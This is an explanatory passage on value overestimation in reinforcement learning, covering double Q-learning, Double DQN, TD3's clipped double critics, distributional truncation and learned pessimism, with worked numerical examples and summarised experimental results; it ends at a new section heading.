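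Other methods keep the policy close to the recorded behaviour or never evaluate an action that is missing from the data. Zhang, Huang and Zhang (2026), in *Pessimistic Auxiliary Policy for Offline Reinforcement Learning*, train two critics and use their disagreement to measure uncertainty. When computing a target, they shift the next action towards one whose estimate is still high after a penalty for this uncertainty.

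This pessimism can go too far, because dock B might really be better. *Peng's Q(λ) for Conservative Value Estimation in Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports that conservative Q-learning penalises rarely seen states too heavily. *Diffusion Policy with Behavioral Advantage Correction for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026) compared estimates with actual returns on two simulated walking datasets. With stronger correction, the error first shrank and then grew, probably because overestimation had turned into underestimation.

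*Moment Matching Q-Learning* (2026) still describes overestimating the value of unfamiliar states and actions as a well-known problem in offline learning. The problem also matters outside benchmarks because, as *ROVE* (2026) notes, robot developers increasingly use learned critics to improve policies from deployment data.

Errors also build up over long tasks, even with better coverage of the possible actions. Park, Frans and colleagues (2025), in *Horizon Reduction Makes RL Scalable*, gave four standard offline methods up to a billion recorded steps, a thousand times the usual amount, on four simulated robot tasks. They made sure the data covered the tasks well, but no method solved all four, and every method failed completely at the hardest, which involved moving a set of cubes.

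Park and colleagues built a simulated combination lock with up to 4,096 states in a row. In each state, one of two actions moves the agent forward and the other sends it back to the start. They compared ordinary DQN with a version that adds up 64 recorded rewards before it bootstraps. Both matched their own targets about equally well, but ordinary DQN's estimates were much further from the true values, and its errors grew with distance from the end. Using larger networks helped little. The experiment shows that errors accumulate, but it measured only their size, so it can't show whether they were overestimates.

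The formula for a constant bias suggests why longer targets help. If an agent bootstraps only every n steps, the error settles at

$$\frac{\gamma^n b}{1-\gamma^n}$$

With γ = 0.99 and n = 64, this is about 1.1b instead of 99b. Longer targets also improved results on many of the robot tasks, although no method mastered all four. But the 64 rewards come from the recorded actions, which may be worse than those the new policy would choose. *Horizon Reduction as Information Loss in Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026) shows that learning only from segments of fixed length can make a good policy indistinguishable from a bad one, even with unlimited data.

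## How does double Q-learning correct the bias, and what does it leave?

The highest of several estimates is too high on average because the error that makes an option rank first also raises its estimated value. In 2010 van Hasselt proposed using one set of estimates to pick the option and a second, independent set to value it. This removes the upward bias but can leave a downward one, and in neural networks it is hard to keep the two sets independent.

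### The double estimator

Suppose the cart keeps two logs of its trips to the docks and enters each trip in only one. It uses log 1 to pick the dock that looks better and log 2 to estimate that dock's value. Van Hasselt named this method the double estimator.

Each log contains one trip to each dock. Both docks are worth 4 and pay either 2 or 6, so the higher estimate in log 1 averages 5, as before. The trips in log 1 had no effect on log 2, so log 2's estimate for the same dock is still equally likely to be 2 or 6 and averages 4, the dock's true value.

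If dock B instead pays 1 or 5, its value is only 3. The four equally likely pairs of estimates for docks A and B in log 1 are then (2, 1), (2, 5), (6, 1) and (6, 5). Dock B has the higher estimate only in (2, 5), so dock A is chosen in the other three cases. Log 2's estimate of the chosen dock averages 4 when that is dock A and 3 when it is dock B, so the overall average is (4 + 3 + 4 + 4)/4 = 3.75, which is 0.25 below dock A's true value of 4. The highest estimate in log 1 averages (2 + 5 + 6 + 6)/4 = 4.75, which is 0.75 above that value.

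The general proof has three steps:

1. Log 1 picks an option, which may or may not be the best one.
2. The logs are independent, so the luck behind this pick has no bearing on log 2. Log 2's estimate for the picked option therefore averages that option's true value.
3. No option is worth more than the best one, so the average over all possible picks can't exceed the best option's value.

If μᵢ is the true value of option i, a* is log 1's pick and X² is an estimate from log 2, then

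$$E\big[X^{2}_{a^*}\big] = E\big[\mu_{a^*}\big] \le \max_i \mu_i$$

The two sides are equal only if the option chosen using log 1 is always a best one. When all options are equally good, any choice is a best one, so the estimate is unbiased. When the options differ but luck can reverse their order in log 1, a worse option is sometimes chosen and the estimate is too low on average.

The underestimate equals the average gap in true value between the best option and the picked one. In Smith and Winkler's example with true values of −1, 0 and 1, the picked option is worth about 0.68 on average. A double estimator with equally noisy logs would therefore be too low by 0.32, while the highest estimate is too high by 0.22. With two options and standard normal errors, the underestimate is largest, at 0.24, when one option is worth about 1.06 more than the other. It shrinks when the options are much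 closer in value, because a wrong pick loses little value, and when they are much further apart, because wrong picks are rare.

*Sharp Bounds on the Winner's Bias under Independent and Nonnegatively Correlated Noise* (2026) proves that the average underestimate can't exceed the average largest error, which also limits the upward bias of the highest estimate. An inferior option can win only if its error exceeds the best option's error by at least the gap between their true values. Because the best option's error averages zero, the average gap is at most the winner's average error, which can't exceed the average largest error.

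The double estimator is too low only when compared with the value of the best option. In the example above, an agent that always picked the option log 1 rated highest would earn 3.75 on average, which is what the double estimator predicts.

Splitting the data also makes the estimates noisier, because each log contains only half the trips. *Estimating the Maximum Expected Value* (2013) analysed cross-validation, a wider family of methods that split data in this way. None of them has an upward bias, but which way of splitting the data is most accurate depends on the setting.

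### Double Q-learning, line by line

Double Q-learning keeps two tables of action values, Q₁ and Q₂, and repeats these steps until the episode ends:

1. The agent chooses an action using both tables. In van Hasselt's experiments it averaged the two estimates for each action and usually took the action with the highest average.
2. It observes the reward r and the next state s′.
3. It picks one table to update, for example by flipping a coin.
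4. If the coin picks Q₁, the agent finds a*, the action with the highest estimate in s′ according to Q₁. It looks up the value of a* in Q₂ and makes the update

$$Q_1(s,a) \leftarrow Q_1(s,a) + \alpha\,\big[\,r + \gamma\, Q_2(s',a^*) - Q_1(s,a)\,\big]$$

5. If the coin picks Q₂, the tables swap roles.
6. The agent continues from s′.

In the warehouse example, suppose Q₁ contains the estimates that misled the cart earlier, 5 for dock A and 3 for dock B, and Q₂ contains 4.2 and 3.4. At the fork, both tables have 4 for left and 3.6 for right. The cart tries the right turn, and a coin flip selects Q₁ for the update. Dock A has the highest estimate in Q₁, so the target uses dock A's value in Q₂, which is 4.2. The target is 0 + 0.9 × 4.2 = 3.78, and with α = 0.5 the estimate for the right turn in Q₁ rises from 3.6 to 3.69. The two tables now average 3.645 for right, which is below the 4 for left,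 so the cart still prefers left. Ordinary Q-learning raised the estimate for right to 4.05, which made the cart prefer the right turn.

A single update can still go wrong. If the coin had picked Q₂, dock A would again have been selected, but its value would have come from Q₁, giving a target of 4.5 and a new estimate of 4.05. Estimates that are too high by chance still enter the targets, but the selection no longer favours them over ones that are too low.

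The proof for the double estimator covers only one step. In the full algorithm, each table learns from targets that contain the other's estimates, so the tables are not fully independent. Van Hasselt nevertheless proved that both converge to the optimal values, under conditions much like those for Q-learning. His proof splits the target for Q₁ into the ordinary Q-learning target and an extra term, γ[Q₂(s′,a*) − Q₁(s′,a*)]. Earlier proofs cover the ordinary target. The extra term vanishes because, on average, each update moves the difference between the tables towards a number no larger than γ times their largest difference over all states and actions.

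### Better policies with similar errors

Besides roulette, van Hasselt tested the algorithm on a three-by-three grid. The agent starts in one corner and has to reach the opposite one. Each step before the goal gives a reward of −12 or +10 with equal probability, an average of −1. Any action at the goal gives +5 and ends the episode. The best policy takes five actions and earns 0.2 per step on average. With γ = 0.95, the starting square is worth about 0.36.

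Over 10,000 learning steps, double Q-learning earned much more reward per step than Q-learning, but its estimate for the starting square was not much closer to 0.36 than Q-learning's.

The direction of the errors probably explains this. Q-learning inflates the value of wandering around the grid but not the value of ending the episode, just as it inflated the value of betting at roulette but not of walking away. Double Q-learning should instead underestimate the value of wandering, which leaves the goal attractive. Its estimates can then be just as wrong and still rank the actions correctly. In preliminary experiments on the same grid, a higher discount factor made Q-learning perform even worse but hardly affected double Q-learning.

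Van Hasselt argued that double Q-learning uses data as efficiently as Q-learning, since the agent can use both tables to choose actions. *The Mean-Squared Error of Double Q-Learning* (Weng, Gupta and colleagues, 2020) found that it learns more slowly at first if both algorithms use the same step size, because each table gets only half the updates. Doubling double Q-learning's step size fixes this. Weng, Gupta and colleagues proved that if the agent also averages the two tables at the end, the long-run mean-squared error equals Q-learning's. The proof assumes that there is only one optimal policy, both algorithms converge and the step sizes shrink in proportion to 1/n.

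In the long run, double Q-learning is no more accurate than Q-learning. Once the estimates are good enough, the best action always has the highest estimate, so there is no maximization bias left to correct. The benefit comes earlier in training. In a pole-balancing task, Q-learning needed 645 episodes on average to find a good policy, while double Q-learning with twice the step size and averaged tables needed 488.

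### Double DQN

DQN already contains two networks. The online network learns continuously. The target network, which DQN uses to compute targets, is an older copy of the online network that stays fixed for thousands of steps at a time so that the targets don't shift with every update. Standard DQN uses the target network both to select the next action and to estimate its value.

Van Hasselt and colleagues changed only the selection. In their Double DQN, the online network picks the action and the target network values it:

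$$r + \gamma\, Q_{\text{target}}\big(s',\ \arg\max_{a'} Q_{\text{online}}(s',a')\big)$$

Double DQN needs no additional network, but its target network is not independent of the online network, since it is a periodic copy of it. Immediately after each copy the two are identical, so Double DQN is briefly the same as Q-learning. To make this happen less often, a tuned version copied the network every 30,000 steps instead of every 10,000.

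In 2016, van Hasselt and colleagues compared DQN and Double DQN on 49 Atari games. DQN overestimated in all of them. In the six games they plotted, Double DQN's predictions ended much closer to the returns its policy earned, and those returns were often higher than DQN's.

The damage was clearest in Asterix and Wizard of Wor. DQN's estimates there grew so large that the plots needed a logarithmic scale, and its scores fell just as the estimates began to rise sharply. The timing alone would not prove that overestimation was responsible, because learning from old data with a neural network can be unstable for other reasons. But Double DQN was much more stable with the same kind of network, data and settings. Only the targets were computed differently, so DQN's way of computing them must have caused much of the error.

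The researchers converted scores to a scale on which random play is 0% and a human player is 100%. The median rose from 93.5% with DQN to 114.7% with Double DQN, and Asterix rose from 70% to 180%. But in the table of raw scores, Double DQN did better in 30 games and worse in 18, and neither algorithm scored in Montezuma's Revenge. In Centipede, the score fell from 63% to 21%. Some of these losses may be due to settings that suited DQN, which the researchers deliberately left unchanged. In Pong, DQN played optimally even though it slightly overestimated its returns.

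### Training two value functions

Nagarajan and colleagues found that Double DQN still overestimates values in 56 of 57 Atari games. The exception is Montezuma's Revenge, where their agents received no rewards. One would expect the remaining overestimation if the delayed copy shares many of the online network's errors.

Deep Double Q-learning is closer to the original 2010 double Q-learning algorithm. It trains two value functions, each learning from targets that the other evaluates. At each update, the two functions learn from different random samples of the same stored experience. In the standard version, they are separate outputs of one network and share all its hidden layers.

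Deep Double Q-learning reduced overestimation in 42 of the 57 games and outperformed Double DQN in 47. Its average score over the middle half of the results was 31% higher. Each of its value functions gets half as many updates as Double DQN's network, which alone could slow the build-up of errors. When the researchers tested this by doubling the number of updates on 11 games, performance dropped, but overestimation was still lower than with Double DQN.

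They also varied how much the two functions share:

| Version | Overestimation | Aggregate score compared with Double DQN |
|---|---|---|
| All hidden layers shared | Lower than Double DQN in 42 of 57 games | +31% |
| Only the early, image-processing layers shared | Lower still, often an underestimate | +32% |
| Two separate networks | Lowest, often an underestimate | +23% |

Making the two value functions more independent lowered the estimates, as the theory predicts, but the version with the lowest estimates did not perform best. Sharing layers probably helps because each function can use the features of the screen image learned while training the other.

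In the original algorithm, each experience updates only one table. Nagarajan and colleagues imitated this on 11 games by giving each function its own memory, which reduced overestimation further. Performance fell slightly with shared layers but substantially with separate networks, perhaps because each network then had to generalise from its half of the data alone.

### Getting stuck below the right value

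Underestimation can also be hard to escape. *On the Estimation Bias in Double Q-Learning* (Ren, Zhu and colleagues, 2021) describes a task with two states. In the first, where the agent starts, it can stay for a reward of 1.1 or leave for a reward of 1. Leaving takes it to the second, where it receives 1 at every step forever. With γ = 0.99, the second state is worth 100, while the first is worth 110 to an agent that always stays. Every update adds a random error between −1 and 1 to each estimate, to imitate the inexact training of a neural network.

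Suppose the estimate for the starting state is 100.16. Staying then appears to be worth 1.1 + 0.99 × 100.16 = 100.26, and leaving is worth 100. This difference is small compared with the errors, so the estimates that select the action favour staying only 62% of the time. Using the other set of estimates to value the selected action adds no bias, so the new estimate averages 0.62 × 100.26 + 0.38 × 100 = 100.16, the same as the old one.

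Two more values reproduce themselves this way. One is 101.16, at which the algorithm selects staying 93% of the time, and the other is the correct value, 110. On average, an estimate just below 101.16 drifts down to 100.16, while one above it climbs to 110. An agent at 100.16 therefore needs a series of lucky errors to get past 101.16. Ren and colleagues compare the wrong values to saddle points, where learning can stall for a long time but not permanently. They simulated 1,000 runs with normally distributed errors, and nearly a third had not found the best solution after 200,000 iterations.

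Each wrong value is also the true value of a policy that leaves by mistake that often. If the agent acts on equally noisy estimates, its predictions match its returns, so comparing them won't reveal the error.

Ren and colleagues correct this by setting a lower bound on the targets. They calculate the bound by planning with a simplified table of the agent's past experience. In the two-state task, a bound of 100.5 was enough to free the agent. The method also improved performance on a set of Atari games. It is not known whether ordinary Q-learning can have several such solutions.

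### Many actions to choose from

In *Revisiting Overestimation Bias Problem of Q-learning*, Li, Tan and colleagues (2026) tested both algorithms with increasing numbers of actions. Their task has one state, and every action returns the agent to it. Each action's reward has a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 10, so every correct value is 0. The table shows the highest estimate after 10,000 steps with γ = 0.95, averaged over 1,000 runs.

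| Number of actions | Q-learning | Double Q-learning |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 24.64 | −27.37 |
| 40 | 32.84 | −40.23 |
| 60 | 36.72 | −48.87 |
| 80 | 39.60 | −53.48 |

Double Q-learning's errors are larger than Q-learning's, even though all actions are equally good and the double estimator should be unbiased. The likely reason is that the agent's early results influence which actions it tries later. Nie, Tian and colleagues (2017) proved in *Why Adaptively Collected Data Have Negative Bias* that averages tend to be too low under such conditions. The agent keeps choosing an action that starts with good luck until the luck averages out, but it neglects one that starts with bad luck, so the low estimate remains. Bootstrapping then enlarges the error up to 19-fold, so a bias of −1.4 per step would be enough to produce an estimate of −27. Double Q-learning did not have this problem in roulette,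 where every trial updated every bet.

Changing only the update rule thus reverses the sign of the error, as one would expect of a training artifact.

Li and colleagues propose a compromise that takes the K actions with the highest values in one table and uses the highest value the other table gives any of them. With K = 1 this is double Q-learning, and with K equal to the number of actions it has an upward bias like Q-learning's. With 80 actions and K = 6, the estimate was only 0.62 too low. But the best K depends on the task, and with 20 actions it was 3. They also tested a neural-network version on six simple games and reported the best of seven settings for each. It beat the other methods in all six, but they had created the large action sets by multiplying small ones by 20 or 40. If they did this by duplicating actions, many had exactly equal values, which is when Q-learning's bias is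 largest.

A single task may even require different corrections in different places. *ADDQ* (Döring, Wille and colleagues, 2025) describes a task in which the agent first chooses between two sides. Each side offers several actions with random rewards, which average above zero on one side and below zero on the other. Q-learning can overrate the losing side if its rewards are noisier or it has more actions. Double Q-learning can underrate the winning side and reject it. Both failures can occur with the same rewards and the same number of actions. Döring and colleagues' algorithm therefore learns the whole distribution of possible returns for each action. It relies more on the double Q-learning update where an action's returns are widely spread compared with those of other actions in the same state, and stays closer to ordinary Q-learning elsewhere.

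## Why do actor-critic agents overestimate, and what does taking the lower of two critics do?

Q-learning compares the value estimates of all the actions in a state and takes the highest. An agent can't do this when actions are continuous, such as the force on a robot's joint, because there are infinitely many to compare. In actor-critic agents for such tasks, the actor outputs an action directly. These agents still overestimate, even though their targets contain no "max".

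### The actor as a maximizer

Suppose the cart must also choose its speed a, and the true value of driving at that speed is 4 − (a − 1)². The best speed is 1, which is worth 4. The critic's estimate adds an error of k(a − 1), where k is equally likely to be +0.4 or −0.4, so the error averages zero at any fixed speed.

Deep Deterministic Policy Gradient (DDPG), a standard algorithm for continuous actions, calculates how the critic's estimate changes with the action, then adjusts the actor's action in the direction that raises the estimate. If k is +0.4, the actor settles at a speed of 1.2, where the estimate is 4.04 and the true value is 3.96. If k is −0.4, it settles at 0.8, where the estimate is again 4.04 and the true value 3.96. The estimate is 0.08 too high in both cases because the actor moves to a speed at which the error is positive.

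The critic's targets use its own value estimate for the actor's next action, so an inflated estimate spreads to earlier states, just as an inflated maximum does in Q-learning.

### Three inequalities

Fujimoto, van Hoof and Meger (2018), in *Addressing Function Approximation Error in Actor-Critic Methods*, proved that a single small update of the actor can produce an overestimate. They compared two updates of equal length. One follows the critic's estimate, as in real training, and leads to a policy π_approx. The other follows the true value, which the agent doesn't know, and leads to a policy π_true. Let Q be the critic's estimate and q the true value of taking an action once and then following the old policy. On average over states,

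$$E[Q(s,\pi_{\text{approx}})] \ge E[Q(s,\pi_{\text{true}})] \ge E[q(s,\pi_{\text{true}})] \ge E[q(s,\pi_{\text{approx}})]$$

1. The first inequality holds because the update that follows the critic's slope raises the critic's estimate at least as much as any other update of the same length. This requires a small step, since a slope is only a reliable guide nearby.
2. The second is an assumption. On average, the critic must not already be too low for the actions of π_true.
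3. The third is the same as the first, but for the true value. The update that follows the true value raises it at least as much as the one that follows the critic.

The two ends of the chain show that the critic's estimate for the updated actor is at least as high as the true value.

Suppose the cart drives at a speed of 1.1 and k is +0.4. It should slow down, but the critic's estimate rises with speed. With a step of 0.05, π_approx drives at 1.15 and π_true at 1.05. The four quantities in the chain are 4.0375, 4.0175, 3.9975 and 3.9775, so the estimate is 0.06 too high after the update.

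If k is −0.4, the second inequality fails, so the proof doesn't apply to this step. Both updates reduce the speed to 1.05, where the critic's estimate is too low by 0.02. But the actor keeps slowing down until it reaches 0.8, where the estimate is too high.

Fujimoto and colleagues also covered updates of unequal length. For these they needed the stricter assumption that the critic is right on average for every policy on the first part of the path towards π_true. Neither version of the proof establishes how large the overestimate is.

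### Overestimation in simulated robots

To test whether the error matters in practice, Fujimoto and colleagues trained DDPG on Hopper and Walker2d, simulated robots with one and two legs. Over a million training steps, they compared the critic's average estimate across 10,000 states with the discounted returns from 1,000 episodes of the current policy, which started from states in the agent's stored experience. The estimates were clearly higher than the returns for both robots. As in roulette, there was no other agent for the error to influence.

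Another experiment on Hopper tested the actor's contribution to the error. Like DQN, DDPG computes its targets with delayed copies of its networks. The researchers varied how quickly these copies followed the originals, including a version with no delay. With a fixed actor, the critic's estimates settled at similar values in every version, although they fluctuated more without a delay. When the actor kept learning from the critic, the versions with little or no delay diverged wildly. The critic used bootstrapping in both cases, so bootstrapping alone did not cause the divergence.

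### Why Double DQN's remedy fails

In the actor-critic version of Double DQN, the current actor picks the next action and the delayed critic estimates its value. Fujimoto and colleagues tried this on both robots and found about as much overestimation as with DDPG.

The remedy depends on differences between the current network and its delayed copy. In Q-learning, a small change in the estimates can switch the greedy action. An actor changes its action gradually, and the copy of the critic stays close to the current critic. In the paper's agents, each update moves the copy 0.5% of the way towards the current critic, so the copy absorbs half of any change within about 140 updates. The copy therefore usually overestimates the same actions as the current critic.

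"Addressing Function Approximation Error in Actor-Critic Methods" also tests the original double Q-learning, with two actors and two critics. Each actor learns to choose actions that its own critic rates highly, and the other critic values those actions for the target. This reduced the overestimation but did not eliminate it, because the critics learn from the same stored experience and from each other's estimates.

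### The lower of two estimates

Suppose the first critic values its actor's next action at 4.04, which is already too high, and the second critic values it at 4.3. Double Q-learning would use 4.3, the worse of the two. Clipped double Q-learning uses the lower estimate:

$$y = r + \gamma \min\big(Q_1(s',a'),\, Q_2(s',a')\big)$$

Here Q₁ and Q₂ are the delayed copies of the two critics, and a′ is the actor's next action. With no immediate reward and γ = 0.9, the target is 0.9 × 4.04 = 3.636. If the second critic's estimate were 3.9, the target would be 3.51. The target can never exceed the one the first critic alone would give.

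To save computation, Fujimoto and colleagues used a single actor, trained to maximize the first critic's estimate. They trained both critics towards the same target and on the same samples, so the critics differ mainly because their networks start with different random weights. Taking the lower estimate corrects an error only where the critics disagree, so if both overrate an action by the same amount, the whole error enters the target.

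Taking the lower of two estimates has an effect only when they differ. In the proof that the method converges with tables, each update moves both tables towards the same target, which multiplies the difference between their entries by 1 − α. The difference eventually vanishes, and the algorithm becomes ordinary Q-learning. Two neural networks can continue to differ because they never fit their targets exactly.

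### What the minimum costs

The minimum of two numbers is their average minus half the distance between them:

$$\min(Q_1,Q_2) = \frac{Q_1+Q_2}{2} - \frac{|Q_1-Q_2|}{2}$$

Suppose both critics are right on average for some action, with independent normal errors of standard deviation s. The difference between their estimates is then normal with standard deviation √2·s, and its average absolute value is 2s/√π, or about 1.13s. The lower estimate is too low by half of this on average, or about 0.56s. With the same errors, the higher of the estimates for two equally good options is too high by the same amount.

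If the second critic's errors were independent of the first's, its estimate for the actor's choice would be right on average, and the lower of the two estimates would be too low on average. Real critics share some of their errors, so the second critic also tends to overestimate the actor's choice, and taking the minimum can correct for this. But shared errors also reduce how much the minimum lowers the estimate. If the errors have a correlation of 0.9, it lowers the estimate by only 0.18s, where s is the standard deviation of each critic's error.

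Bootstrapping enlarges underestimates as well as overestimates. If the critics disagreed by the same amount in every state, a deduction of 0.56s per step would add up to about 56s at γ = 0.99.

Fujimoto and colleagues accept that taking the minimum can underestimate values because the actor avoids actions with low estimates, so those errors spread less. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* gives a similar reason: underestimation may slow the actor's improvement, whereas overestimation can draw the actor towards actions that only look good. The minimum also favours states where the critics' errors are small, since it lowers the estimates less there. But an agent that avoids uncertain actions may never find out that some of them are good.

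### TD3 and its ablation

Fujimoto and colleagues' full algorithm, Twin Delayed Deep Deterministic policy gradient (TD3), adds two other changes to DDPG:

- **Delayed updates.** The actor and the delayed copies change only once for every two updates of the critics. The critics can thus reduce their errors before the actor responds to them.
- **Target smoothing.** Before valuing the next action, the algorithm adds a little random noise to it. Over many samples, this averages the critic's estimate over similar actions, so a narrow, erroneous peak has less effect on the targets.

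The researchers then ran an ablation, removing one part at a time. They also replaced the clipped targets with the two earlier remedies. The table shows average returns over ten runs of a million steps. HalfCheetah is a two-legged running robot and Ant is a four-legged one.

| Version | HalfCheetah | Hopper | Walker2d | Ant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full TD3 | 9,533 | 3,305 | 4,565 | 4,185 |
| Without clipping | 9,793 | 1,837 | 2,579 | 850 |
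| Without delayed updates | 9,591 | 2,407 | 4,696 | 3,754 |
| Without target smoothing | 8,988 | 2,393 | 4,034 | 4,155 |
| Double Q-learning targets | 9,434 | 1,774 | 3,100 | 2,446 |
| Double DQN targets | 10,307 | 2,156 | 3,117 | 1,092 |

Removing clipping reduced the return on Ant by 80% but raised it slightly on HalfCheetah. Adding only clipping to a retuned DDPG raised the return on Ant from 564 to 3,819 but lowered it on HalfCheetah from 8,401 to 6,470.

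The ablation measured returns, and the researchers compared value estimates with returns only on Hopper and Walker2d. Overestimation is a likely reason for the collapse on Ant, but they did not measure it there. Less overestimation also did not always mean a higher return, since on Hopper and Walker2d double Q-learning targets overestimated less than Double DQN targets but performed no better.

### Dropping the highest predictions

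Taking the minimum allows only coarse control over the size of the correction. If the critics' errors are independent and normal, it lowers the estimate by an average of 0.56 standard deviations with two critics and 0.85 with three, and no amount in between is possible. Maxmin Q-learning, which takes the minimum over a chosen number of critics, has the same limitation.

*Controlling Overestimation Bias with Truncated Mixture of Continuous Distributional Quantile Critics* (Kuznetsov, Shvechikov and colleagues, 2020) made smaller adjustments possible. Its critics are distributional, so they predict the spread of possible returns as well as the average. Each of five critics outputs 25 numbers, called atoms, that represent equally likely returns. The algorithm pools the 125 atoms, drops the highest few and trains every critic towards targets built from the rest. Dropping two atoms per critic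 removes 8% of the total. The actor still learns to maximise the average of all the atoms, because the critics have already learned from truncated targets.

Truncation also lowers correct predictions. Suppose a critic correctly predicts that a dock yields a return of 2 or 6 with equal probability, using 12 atoms at each value. Dropping the two highest atoms lowers the average from 4 to 3.82. Truncation lowers the estimate more where returns vary more, whether or not the critic is wrong.

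Kuznetsov and colleagues first tested truncation on a task with a single state, where they could calculate the true values. The agent chose an action between −1 and 1 and received a noisy reward, and the critics learned from 50 recorded actions. They compared truncation with averaging 3 to 50 critics and with taking the minimum of 2 to 10 critics. Truncation had the smallest bias and the least variable errors.

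They then compared truncation with TD3 and soft actor-critic (SAC), which also uses the lower of two critics and rewards the actor for keeping its actions varied. On Humanoid, a simulated human-shaped robot, truncation had an average score of 9,540 over ten runs, compared with 7,760 for SAC and 5,400 for TD3. On Ant, it averaged 8,010, compared with 6,160 for SAC and 5,680 for TD3.

The researchers chose how many atoms to drop for each task based on the results. The best number per critic was five on Hopper, two on Walker2d, Ant and Humanoid, and zero on HalfCheetah. With none dropped, the method still beat SAC on HalfCheetah by 18,090 to 12,410, so that gain must have come from its other changes, such as larger networks and more critics.

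They also checked how many atoms the algorithm dropped from each critic. With two critics, about 65% of the dropped atoms in a typical state came from one critic and 35% from the other, but over all the stored experience the shares were almost equal. The critics overestimated in different states and neither was consistently more optimistic, as one would expect if their disagreements came from random differences in training.

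### Learning how much to subtract

*Learning Pessimism for Reinforcement Learning* (Cetin and Celiktutan, 2023) presents a method that lets the agent adjust the correction during training. The method takes the average of the critics' estimates and subtracts β times the average distance between pairs of estimates. With two critics and β = 0.5, the result is exactly the lower estimate. For example, estimates of 5 and 4 give 4.5 − 0.5 × 1 = 4. Changing β can make the correction any size.

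They first measured how much correction an agent needs, using two versions of SAC on three robot tasks. One version had no penalty, and the other had a penalty equivalent to clipping. They ran each version ten times and compared its value estimates with the returns. The bias varied across tasks, stages of training, and even runs that differed only in their random seed, so no fixed β could have removed it everywhere.

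The method adjusts β by comparing the targets, which use the actor's current choices, with the critics' estimates for recorded actions. It assumes that the estimates for recorded actions are right on average, because the current actor did not choose those actions for their high estimates. The method raises β if the targets are higher on average than these estimates and reduces it if they are lower.

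The assumption can fail because the critics learn from the same targets. If every estimate is too high by the same amount, the targets are too high by slightly less, as in van der Laan and Kallus's calibration test. The rule then lowers β when it should raise it. Cetin and Celiktutan acknowledge that bias can get into the estimates, but found the method worked well from a range of initial β values.

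After 100,000 steps, the researchers' agent averaged 5,155 on Humanoid and 4,933 on Ant. Another agent with many critics, which took the minimum of a randomly chosen pair, averaged 1,460 and 3,160. The two agents' critics also had different network designs, but the researchers found that their design made only a small difference.

### Corrections scaled to uncertainty

Özalp (2026), in *Stochastic Actor-Critic*, uses one critic instead of several. It outputs a mean μ and a standard deviation σ, which describes how much the target for an action varies over a single step. This variation comes from random rewards and moves, and from changes in the actor. Leaving out the reward for varied actions, the target is

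$$r + \gamma\,\big(\mu(s',a') - \beta\,\sigma(s',a')\big)$$

The actor is also trained to maximize μ − βσ, the critics' mean estimate minus a penalty for their disagreement. Özalp argues that disagreement is a poor basis for a penalty, because it marks unfamiliar actions that the agent should try. Özalp also proves an upper bound on the overestimation from one update. The bound grows with the variance of the critic's predictions and with how fully the actor exploits them.

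Özalp tested five values of β on nine tasks and compared the critic's predictions with the returns. A higher β lowered the predictions and eventually made them too low. Four of the tasks show how much the best value varies (in LunarLander, the agent lands a spacecraft in wind and turbulence):

| Task | β = 0 | β = 0.125 | β = 0.25 | β = 0.375 | β = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Humanoid | 5,624 | 8,407 | 8,278 | 7,587 | 6,931 |
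| Hopper | 1,132 | 1,309 | 2,643 | 3,318 | 3,364 |
| HalfCheetah | 14,490 | 12,300 | 13,385 | 11,042 | 7,603 |
| LunarLander | 266 | 264 | 157 | 14 | −78 |

As with truncation, HalfCheetah needed no correction and Hopper needed the largest one tested. Özalp suggests that the best β may vary because tasks differ in how random they are and how often they give rewards.

With the best settings for each task, the single-critic agent beat, on eight of the nine tasks, a similar agent that used the lower of two critics' estimates. It had the highest score of all four algorithms on four tasks.

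The penalty also changes which policy the agent learns. In a simple navigation task, agents with a low β went straight through a zone where they risked a large negative reward, while agents with a high β took a detour, even though the straight route had the higher expected return. Özalp trained only one agent for each β, so this result illustrates the effect more than it measures it.

*Collaborative Weighting with Pessimistic Critic for Mitigating Overestimation in Off-Policy Reinforcement Learning* (Gao, Lai and colleagues, 2026) combines a penalty of this kind with two critics. For each critic, the method multiplies the predicted standard deviation by the absolute value of a random number and subtracts the result from the estimate. At the paper's usual setting, this deduction averages about 0.71 standard deviations. The method then takes the lower of the two adjusted estimates. It also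 gives uncertain samples less weight when training the critics, so a sample with twice the average uncertainty counts a quarter as much.

On six robot tasks, their agent averaged 5,792 over ten runs, compared with 4,127 for SAC and 4,358 for TD3. The gap between its estimates and the true returns also fluctuated less during training. In another test, they added a random bonus, averaging 1, to every fiftieth reward. The agent's value errors grew considerably on all three tasks, but its performance hardly changed. SAC did worse on HalfCheetah and Ant and better on Hopper.

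Gao and colleagues warn that too much pessimism can make a good action look worse than a bad one, but their numerical example doesn't show this. Two actions are worth 1 and 2, and after errors and penalties their estimates are 1 and 1.6, so the better action still ranks first. To reverse the order, the better action's penalty would have to exceed 1.1, instead of the 0.5 they use.

Some recent algorithms look for a better next action than the actor's by comparing several candidates, which brings back an explicit maximum. Zou, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *CARE-VI*, try to limit the resulting bias in four steps:

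1. Two critics score each candidate by their average estimate minus a multiple of their disagreement.
2. The algorithm keeps a shortlist of the best candidates, which is longer when the scores are too close to separate reliably.
3. A third critic helps to choose from the shortlist and values the chosen action. The first two critics' average caps this value.
4. The algorithm mixes the result into the usual target, with less weight when the evidence is uncertain.

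They added this procedure to three existing algorithms and tested each on four robot tasks. It had the highest average return in all 12 combinations, and with TD3 on Ant it raised the return from 4,306 to 6,366. But each result comes from only three runs, and the lead over the next best method was often smaller than the variation between runs.

A simpler experiment by Zou and colleagues isolates the cause of the bias. The true value of an action a between −1 and 1 is 1 − a², so the best action is 0. The first critic overestimates the value at a = 0.55 as 1.15 instead of 0.70, which makes this action look best. When the first critic both selected and evaluated the action, a large overestimate built up over 120 steps. When a third critic evaluated the same choices, the bias stayed near zero. The choices were no better, because the first critic still made them.

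Scoring the actions by the first two critics' average minus their disagreement also improved the choices. The second critic's error at 0.55 was half the first's, so their average was 1.04, still above the 1 at the best action. Subtracting their disagreement of 0.23 lowered the score to 0.81. However, the researchers gave the third critic an error in a different place, and critics that learn from the same experience may share the first critic's error.

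## Does an inflated estimate ever help the agent that holds it?

When Fujimoto and colleagues removed clipping, which lowers value estimates, from TD3, the agent did far worse on Ant but slightly better on HalfCheetah, so lower estimates don't always bring more reward. One possible reason is that an agent with high estimates tries actions it would otherwise neglect, and some of them turn out to be good.

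### Two kinds of optimism

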